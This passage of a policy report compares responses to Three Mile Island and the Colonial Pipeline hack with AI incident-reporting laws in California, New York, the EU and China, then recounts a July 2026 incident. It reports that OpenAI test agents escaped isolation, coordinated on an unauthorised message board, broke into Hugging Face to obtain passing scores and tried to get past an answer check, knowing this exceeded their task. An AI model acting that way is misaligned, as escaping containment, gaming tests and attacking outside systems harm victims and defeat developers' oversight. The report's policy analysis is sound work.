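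The NRC could make most of its own changes under its existing licensing powers. It expanded a 1977 scheme so that every plant had at least two resident inspectors, who live nearby and work only on that plant. It set up an operations centre staffed day and night, and required plants to notify it immediately of any significant event. Some governments now require similar incident reporting from AI developers. Operators got better training and instruments, and plants began holding regular emergency drills with state and local agencies.

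### Why the industry's own inspectors lasted

Kemeny's commission also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Although no law required them to, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) two months later, in December 1979. INPO is a non-profit body that inspects their plants.

The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its inspections. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing and reviewing the report.

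INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. At a yearly conference, its president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and read out every grade. Any executive whose plant had scored a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

The political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed more than a hundred people for *Hostages of Each Other* to find out why this worked. His explanation, which gives the book its title, is that after 1979 executives believed the public and the regulator would blame the whole industry for a second serious accident. Every utility's permission to run its reactors therefore depended on the worst-run plant in the country, which gave good operators a selfish reason to put pressure on bad ones. Other utilities had already felt the effects of Three Mile Island within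 weeks, when the NRC had reactors from the same manufacturer shut down for modifications.

Insurance gave reactor owners another reason to create INPO. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's insurance, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. Jack Devanney, an engineer and a harsh critic of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains INPO's creation. He probably overstates its importance, because in 1979 the law capped the contribution at $5 million per reactor, which a large utility could afford. Three Mile Island's clean-up cost about $1 billion, and the ruined reactor had been in commercial service for three months. Owners had far more to lose from an accident at their own plant than from contributing to the bill for someone else's. Devanney is more persuasive when he argues that a plant outside INPO would find it almost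 impossible to get insurance, which makes membership effectively compulsory.

But peer pressure had limits. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. INPO's president took his complaints to the owner's board only after the closure, and the company's top executives soon left.

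The oil spill commission drew the same conclusion from cases where no regulator backed up the industry's own efforts. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the biggest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The banks badly misjudged the housing market, and in 2008 the agency's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

INPO also keeps its grades secret. The secrecy probably makes engineers more candid with inspectors, and INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. But people living near a reactor can't find out how it scored. A campaign group sued the NRC for reports that INPO had shared with the agency, and lost in 1992.

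### Safer plants, and fewer of them

The safety record since then is good. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) reports that the average number of significant events per reactor has stayed close to zero for more than 25 years. Outside of tests, reactors trigger their safety systems less than once a year on average, and workers' radiation doses are a small fraction of what they were in 1985. The NRC has an interest in presenting these figures favorably, but they would be hard to fake for decades with inspectors at every site.

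INPO's share of the improvement is much harder to determine, because the NRC's new rules, better equipment and greater experience came in the same years. Commercial incentives also helped. Well-run plants break down less, so owners had a financial reason to keep paying for inspections in years without an accident. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and have produced around 90 per cent since the early 2000s.

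There were also lapses. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that plants had not finished, some of which the NRC had treated as settled since 1978. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that a Republican Congress weakened enforcement in the 1990s. In 1999 the NRC abolished the office it had set up after the accident to analyse operating experience, and moved the work elsewhere. Three years later, workers at Davis-Besse, the source of the unheeded 1977 warning, found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Neither the resident inspectors nor INPO had caught it.

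European regulators began requiring filters on the vents that release gas from an overpressurised reactor building, but American and Japanese regulators did not, according to Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation*. In 2011, three reactor buildings at Fukushima released unfiltered gas, and about 100,000 people had to move away for the long term. NRC staff then recommended filters, which would cost $15–20 million per reactor, but the commissioners did not require them.

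Critics on the other side think the reforms after Three Mile Island were too expensive. After 1979, new rules forced builders to redesign half-finished plants while interest rates were above 10 per cent. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. The first reactors both planned and finished after the accident, at Vogtle in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Coal plants supplied much of the electricity instead, and air pollution from coal kills people every year. Anyone who credits the reforms with preventing accidents should also count some of those deaths against them.

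Orders for reactors had collapsed before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis and utilities no longer needed so many plants. The accident made the decline worse. The decline may even have helped the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which kept dealing with the same few dozen plant owners, because no newcomer arrived to undercut them on safety.

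### Colonial Pipeline and the pipeline directives

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. On 7 May 2021, staff found the company's business computers infected with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The hackers had got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. Colonial shut down the pipeline because it did not know how far the hackers had reached, and it paid a ransom of $4.4 million. RTO Insider's *TSA Issues New Pipeline Cybersecurity Requirements* reports that the shutdown disrupted supplies for about a week. Thousands of petrol stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill up.

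The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been responsible for pipeline security since 2001 but had relied on voluntary guidelines. It issued its first mandatory directive on 27 May, less than three weeks after the attack, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Operators had to name a security coordinator who could be reached at any hour and report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 12 hours. A second directive in July, which like the first needed no new law, required protective measures. An oversight board ratified it on 17 August, according to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

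Because TSA moved quickly, its second directive prescribed measures that suited office computers better than pumps and valves, and operators objected. In July 2022, TSA replaced it with a version that sets the results operators must achieve and lets them propose how to achieve them (TSA, 2022).

The directives expire after about a year unless TSA renews them, as TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D* (2024) shows. TSA has kept renewing them, including under a new president. *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a guide by the security company Dragos, says the latest version it covers took effect in May 2025. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* reports that in early 2026 about 100 operators were still sending TSA a yearly plan for testing their defences, and TSA was seeking approval to collect the paperwork for three more years. On its figures, the paperwork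 takes each operator about 800 hours a year.

A permanent rule has taken much longer. When TSA first renewed the directives, it promised to start writing one, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *TSA revises pipeline cybersecurity directives at one-year mark, plans formal rulemaking*. It published a proposal in November 2024. Without a final rule, the requirements stay in force only if TSA renews them every year.

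### A slow law and a short-lived board

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022. The act requires companies that run essential services to tell CISA about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24. But the duty begins only when CISA issues a final rule defining who must report what. Congress gave the agency two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to finish it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

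CISA published its proposed cyber incident reporting rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 300,000 organisations. Many of them asked for a narrower rule that fitted better with the reports they already had to file elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025) reports that the agency missed its October 2025 deadline and aimed for May 2026. Then a lapse in DHS funding forced it to cancel public meetings in the spring. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reports that it held the meetings in June and set a new target of September.

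The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). More than four and a half years after the act, only federal civilian agencies have a general duty to report to CISA, although separate TSA directives have covered pipelines. CISA, which would have to read the reports, has also lost around 1,000 workers (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*).

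The Cyber Safety Review Board started faster. Biden ordered it created days after the Colonial attack, though mainly because of earlier Russian hacking, and it began work in February 2022. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) compares it loosely with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Unlike the transportation board, the cyber board had members with other full-time jobs, some at technology companies, and could not compel anyone to give evidence.

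The Cyber Safety Review Board never investigated Colonial Pipeline, but it still did useful work. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft's poor security culture had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email, and Microsoft tied part of its executives' pay to security soon afterwards.

In January 2025, DHS dismissed all members of the Cyber Safety Review Board and, in the same purge of advisers, ended its AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). In its memo, DHS cited "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The members were then studying a Chinese hack of American phone companies. MeriTalk reported that four Democratic senators asked for the board to be restored, but it was not.

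Congress is now considering replacements. A bill from Senator Ed Markey would create a five-member board with subpoena power to investigate hacks by AI agents, including near misses (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The Senate would confirm its members for five-year terms. In November, members of both parties proposed another cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Neither bill has become law.

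Such setbacks are now common in American cybersecurity. CSC 2.0, a project that tracks the recommendations of a commission Congress set up in 2019, found in its 2025 annual report that nearly a quarter of the recommendations the government had fully implemented no longer counted as fully implemented.

### Why the results differed

| Change | Who made it | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| NRC inspectors and reporting duties | Regulator, existing powers | In force |
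| INPO | The utilities themselves | Still inspecting plants |
| Pipeline security directives | TSA, existing powers | In use in early 2026, renewed yearly |
| Cyber incident reporting law | Congress | Final rule under White House review in November 2026 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | President, by order | No members since January 2025 |

In both cases the first changes came from agencies that already had the power to make them. Chatham House, a British policy institute, finds the same pattern in larger crises, which tend to speed up existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones. One of its examples, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, was also contained. It infected more than 200,000 computers in a day before a researcher stopped it by buying a web address, and it cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain's new national cybersecurity centre coordinated the response, and the country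 later reformed how it handles such attacks. Little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act.

Existing powers explain why the response started quickly better than they explain why parts of it lasted. The president's order creating the review board was as quick to issue as TSA's directives and no easier to cancel, yet the directives outlasted the board. About 100 operators have built the directives into their yearly work, and TSA has staff to check on them. Much like the White House pandemic office, the board did nothing that outsiders needed in an ordinary month, and some of the companies it might have investigated were probably glad when it ended.

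A repeat also threatened the nuclear industry more than the pipeline industry. Another meltdown could have closed every reactor in the country. When Colonial stopped, other pipelines kept running, and some could sell more. Most of the cost fell on drivers and airlines. Colonial lost a week's business and the ransom it paid, though the government recovered part of the ransom. A year later, the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed a fine of just under $1 million. Pipeline companies had little reason to pay for inspecting one another, and they founded nothing like INPO.

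Nuclear plants also had determined critics. Local groups fighting reactors such as Diablo Canyon in California had taught themselves enough engineering and law to challenge a plant in detail, and they kept watching after news coverage faded. Few people cared as much about the password security of a fuel pipeline.

The Kemeny Commission dissolved as planned after delivering its report. This did little harm because the NRC and INPO kept studying each year's failures and sharing the results with other plants. When the Cyber Safety Review Board's members lost their posts, however, nobody had taken over the board's work.

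INPO may be hard to copy, though. American utilities in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so a company lost nothing by showing another utility's engineers its mistakes, and state regulators usually let it charge customers for the cost. Oil companies do compete. In 2011 the oil spill commission urged them to set up an equivalent of INPO, separate from the industry's lobbying. The companies instead put their safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobby group.

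## Rules and plans for AI incidents in 2026

AI companies have nothing like INPO. The closest thing is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that these companies have agreed to share information about risks, but the forum does not inspect or grade them.

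Before the July 2026 break-in, California and the European Union required developers to report serious incidents, and New York had passed a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. But these laws were written mainly for disasters, and they might not cover a serious incident that causes limited harm.

### Who must report what, and to whom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, which would have required shutdown mechanisms and outside audits and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. He then appointed a group of experts, and legislators based SB 53 on some of their recommendations. It passed the Senate 37–0 and the Assembly 45–7, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025).

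New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same text. In the EU, the AI Act of 2024 creates the duty, and a code of practice from July 2025 supplies the details. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model | Large developers of such models | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
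| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Much the same as California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
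| What can follow | Review, referral to other authorities, fines of up to $1 million | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Demands for information, tests of the model, orders to fix or withdraw it, fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California definition is precise enough to test on an example. In the text published by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, a critical safety incident is any of these:

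1. Someone steals, changes or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law defines this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.
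3. The developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's network and does $20 million of damage before engineers stop it. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is a fiftieth of the threshold, so the first three definitions don't apply. The fourth might apply if the agent hid its actions from its own developer, but the developer would have to report the incident only if it decided that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

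The 24-hour deadline does not close this gap, because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If an agent came one step from cutting off a hospital's power, that alone would not make the event a critical safety incident.

This narrowness was partly deliberate. The Secure AI Project, one of the groups that sponsored the bill, praised its "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents" in a letter that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses quotes. One reasonable argument for a tight definition is that companies need to know what they can be fined for. CISA has spent more than four years writing a much broader reporting rule for cyber incidents and still hasn't finished it.

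The follow-up to a report is a bigger weakness. A developer must give Cal OES the date, its reasons for thinking the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and must say whether the event involved a model in internal use. Cal OES must review the report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but the law gives it no power to inspect the model or order a fix. Only the attorney general can seek a fine, and only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they face no fine under the act if they don't.

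Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, which is linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The company that was broken into could use it, but Cal OES does not have to read reports from the public.

The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES will publish a yearly summary, but Johnson (2025) reported for CalMatters that it will not identify the models involved. INPO is secretive too, but it alerts the NRC to serious problems, and the NRC can shut down a reactor.

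The EU has the strongest powers of the three. Its code gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The agent's break-in appears to fall under the five-day deadline, but a company might argue that the break-in caused no "serious harm" under the act, which sets no numerical threshold for the term. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

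The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. The EU has postponed its main rules for those systems until at least December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review.

### The federal government's voluntary framework

The US government has no general incident reporting law for AI developers. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

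Early access could help officials find a dangerous capability before the public gets the model. But it is not a system for handling incidents, which can happen after release or while a company is using a model internally. A voluntary framework also cannot oblige anyone to report them. Companies may have privately agreed to report incidents, but outsiders can't check. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

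The government can act much more forcefully under its existing powers. Lawfare reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

### China's four phases

China has included AI in its general system for managing emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the risks to monitor. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

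In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, providers should prepare a response in advance, monitor their models' inputs and outputs with automated tools, act quickly when an incident occurs, and review their performance afterwards. For the break-in described above, the last phase would mean working out why nobody noticed the agent sooner and rehearsing the same situation with staff.

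The guidelines are only advice, and China's binding rules mostly cover the period before release. Providers of public AI services that could influence opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment, which covers matters such as discrimination and "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues think preparation for an AI catastrophe is still underdeveloped. They want regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which developers commit to test for certain dangerous capabilities and say what precautions they will take if they find them.

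Experience with voluntary commitments elsewhere supports making such policies compulsory. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, twenty companies promised to publish them, but eight had not done so. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

China's existing regulators can act quickly, though. In early 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, without waiting for a disaster. But it is easier for a government to restrict software in its own offices than to make a private developer explain a failure.

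### Three proposals for something better

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, instead proposes defining an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a company's "national security case". The company would write this case before releasing a frontier model, as a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat.

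Suppose the company claims that its model can't help an amateur find and exploit a flaw in real software. If a user gets that help from the model, it counts as an incident, even if the user never attacks anyone. The company would have to report it to a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, get access to the model to find the cause, and then require every relevant developer to make the same improvements.

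The last power is the most important, and no American AI law provides it. It resembles what the NRC did after Three Mile Island, when it changed the rules for all plants because of an accident at one. The proposal's main weakness is that companies would write their own cases. A company could limit what it had to report by claiming very little, so someone would have to check that the claims were strong enough. The proposal also covers only models that the public can already use, so it would not apply to an agent that escaped during internal testing, although Ortega notes that companies could write such cases for internal use too.

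A second proposal, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), uses eight criteria in sequence to decide which incidents other countries need to hear about. The first criteria are whether AI helped cause the event and whether an exclusion applies, such as military use. Three kinds of event then go straight to international escalation, even if no one has been harmed: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. For other events, the criteria cover related incidents, the severity of the harm, whether it crosses borders and whether it is reversible. A final check is meant to catch near misses.

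When the group applied its criteria to ten real incidents, it judged that five needed escalation, two needed an alert and three needed no action. The exercise is useful, but it is a weak test because the same group wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results. Some of the results also look odd. An incident in which an autonomous agent was "strategically misaligned" led only to an alert, though it was included to represent loss of control, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin was judged to need no action.

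Gomez and colleagues' criticism of the existing laws is stronger. Both SB 53 and the EU act mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, but a developer whose weights are stolen may never find out what the thief did with them. The International Health Regulations handle this better by requiring a country to report a single case of smallpox before anyone knows how many people will die. Gomez and colleagues quote a definition from SB 53 that includes property damage, but that definition applies to whistleblowers. The definition for company reports requires death or injury, so the reporting requirement is narrower than they say.

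EU rules for banks and other financial firms offer a possible middle way between California's very high thresholds for reporting AI incidents and the EU's vague ones. They set several smaller triggers for reporting a computer failure, such as 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or a loss of over €100,000. A loss threshold of that size would easily cover the $20 million break-in.

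*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines what happens once prevention has failed. Company policies specify when a developer will stop or restrict its own model, but include little about how it would work with the cloud company hosting the model, the victim, other developers and the government. In an emergency, these organisations might be working out how to cooperate for the first time.

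The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan describing when it would act, what it would do and with what resources. The authority could then spot gaps, for instance if a developer's plan relied on a cloud company to cut off an agent and the cloud company had no plan to do so. Good plans might count in bids for government contracts, and a company could forfeit a bond if it failed to act as promised.

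Mengesha argues that AI institutions have to develop this capacity before a focusing event. Other fields built theirs over decades, often after accidents, but AI may leave less time between a small failure and a severe one. The argument seems right about plans and legal powers. TSA could act within weeks of the Colonial attack because it already had the authority. Whole institutions may not have to exist beforehand, since INPO and the NRC's operations centre both came after Three Mile Island.

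There is also a political problem, which the paper describes. Readiness benefits everyone a little, while a few companies bear the cost, so they invest too little in it. Pandemic preparedness went unfunded for much the same reason. A registry would need support from the companies that had to file the plans, or from a government willing to force them, before an incident had persuaded either.

### How organisations respond in practice

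Two studies have looked at what organisations do after an AI incident, using public databases compiled largely from news reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database, which is modelled on aviation safety records. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. Only five were official statements that the system's developer or user had issued unprompted. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. In the official statements, the companies promised to learn from what had happened but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

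The other tagged reports mostly recorded remarks to journalists or the reactions of other people. Big responses occurred even without a company to blame. After pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of girls there, parents organised, police investigated, and state politicians promised new laws. Richards and colleagues suggest that people pushed harder for legislation because they had no other route to redress. They also found some signs, based on a handful of cases, that companies respond more seriously when the victim is an organisation, which would matter for a break-in at another company.

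*When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is much broader but less detailed. The researchers took 9,705 entries from three databases, with one news article for each, and used a language model to extract and classify the responses. About 29 per cent of the articles had no extractable response. Among the 6,893 entries they classified, the most common single response was an investigation, at 30 to 43 per cent depending on the database. Legal or regulatory action by courts, police and regulators combined appeared in 34 to 45 per cent. Organisations restricted or withdrew the system in about a fifth to a quarter of entries, and denied responsibility or avoided the issue in only 3 to 4 per cent.

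The two studies are compatible, even though the larger one sounds more encouraging. It counted anything anyone reportedly did, including lawsuits against the company and promises that nobody checked. News outlets are more likely to cover lawsuits than quiet engineering fixes, and they may not write about a company that says nothing, so the figure for denial and avoidance is probably too low.

Neither study can show whether an organisation changed its practices or prevented a repeat. Applying Birkland's test of learning means tracing how an event led to a finding and the finding to a change, which requires the kind of detail that aviation investigators publish. The AI databases rarely contain that detail, and California's anonymised summaries will not provide it.

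### Where the reporting rules are fragile

The durability tests give a mixed picture of the two regimes in force.

| Test | California, SB 53 | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| In law | Yes | Yes, though the code is voluntary |
| Recurring money | None in the act itself | Yes, from the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Existing Cal OES staff; no posts in the act | Yes, in the AI Office |
| Used between emergencies | A little | Yes, mainly to check compliance |
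| Survived a change of leadership | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

California's law has the more obvious funding problem. The state's Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year, roughly what the White House pandemic office cost, for eight staff, including lawyers and analysts. It said it could not do the work without extra funding, but the bill provided none. The department's estimate also included reviewing incident reports, a job the final bill gives to Cal OES. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses did not estimate what that would cost Cal OES.

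Cal OES can probably spare a few people. The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 gave it $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to the California Senate Budget Committee, and it already runs the state's cybersecurity centre. But it also handles fires, floods and earthquakes. If there is no dedicated funding for reading AI reports, a manager can move the staff who do it to more urgent work without anyone announcing a cut.

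The narrow definition of an incident makes this more likely. American nuclear plants must report any significant event to the NRC, so its operations centre has work to do even in years without an accident. Cal OES could go a long time without receiving a report of a critical safety incident. Large developers must also send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, which gives it some regular work. But a developer can propose a different schedule, and the law doesn't specify what the office should do with the summaries.

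Outsiders get little from the system in an ordinary month, either. A hospital or bank can't use a confidential report to protect itself, and a yearly total would come too late. SB 53 has supporters who might defend it, including unions and the AI safety groups that sponsored the bill. Employees who work on safety may also value its whistleblower protections. But nobody uses the system for routine decisions the way county health officials use sewage results to decide where to send vaccination teams.

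The EU's AI Office is in a better position because it has its own staff, and companies that signed the code must send it their safety policies and reports on new models whether or not anything has gone wrong. It could use this routine contact to get to know the companies before an emergency. The greater risk in Europe is that governments will weaken the rules. They have already delayed those for high-risk systems.

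New York's system has not started yet. The Department of Financial Services charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, and a similar charge on AI developers would give the new office a steady income.

California's law will soon be under a new governor, since Newsom leaves office in January 2027, the month the first yearly summary is due. Congress could also override the law. Zhang and colleagues point out that a president generally can't do so alone, although a December 2025 executive order was aimed at state AI laws. If there are federal reporting standards, SB 53 lets developers follow those instead, provided Cal OES finds them at least as strict.

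The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer," but does not require it to review the definition of "critical safety incident."

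## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and what followed

In July 2026, when California's reporting law had been in force for six months, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some got out, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

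### What the agents did

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. The investigation was for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, although the written report gives the number as "tens of thousands". Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack.

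Unnoticed mistakes in the test made some of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway and organised themselves to do it, with one agent giving hundreds of assignments to others. Hugging Face believes the attackers wanted the answers to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but still joined in. Much of the effort went into getting past a check on how they had reached their answers. As far as the investigators know, that effort was pointless, because OpenAI had never built the check into the test.

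The investigation was more independent than a company's report on itself, but it was small. Three people spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, far less than INPO devotes to a routine inspection of one nuclear plant. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

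OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could cover and could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions were affected by a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat were outside their scope, so they could establish much of what happened but not whether OpenAI had learned from it.

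The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained access to five customer datasets and several service credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets. The break-in counts as serious but bounded because it harmed an outside company but ended within days and left the wider economy untouched. The way it ended is less reassuring, because many of the agents stopped early on 12 July for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and their report does not show that anyone deliberately stopped the attack.

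### What Congress did, from July to December

Members of Congress quickly introduced bills in response. The table lists the main federal steps and where each stood in early December.

| Date | Step | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced in the House | In committee |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act introduced in the House | Not passed; one sponsor has published a revised version |
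| 9 September | Stop Rogue AI Act introduced in the House, after its sponsors announced it on 3 September | Not passed |
| 16 September | Senator John Kennedy tries to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked by one senator's objection |
| 30 September | Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee holds a hearing on the break-in | No law has resulted |
| Early December | MONITOR Act introduced in the Senate; draft of the SAFE AI Act published in the House | Too new for a vote |

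The first two bills were mostly written before the public knew about the break-in, so in Kingdon's terms the proposals were ready when the problem arrived. The draft of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out. Its sponsors, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, cited the break-in when they announced the bill ten days later. The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which was already public when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compared it with state laws.

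The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would receive incident reports and license the auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The earlier draft gave companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The bill gives them 72 hours, and three of its four kinds of incident don't require any harm to have occurred, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. The break-in may have influenced the shorter deadline, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

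The Stop Rogue AI Act is a more direct response, but a weaker one. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal technical standards body, a year to publish guidance on using AI agents securely. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though companies bidding for federal contracts would face pressure to meet them. The bill would mainly help organisations track the agents on their own networks. That might help a company like Hugging Face notice an intruder sooner, but it would do little to stop an agent from escaping its developer's test.

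Congress had also been away for much of the time since the disclosure, and had still not returned on 10 September, when *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill being drafted by senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance before 2027. By then members were also reacting to a warning from a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, who said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That weekend the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said the industry should slow down.

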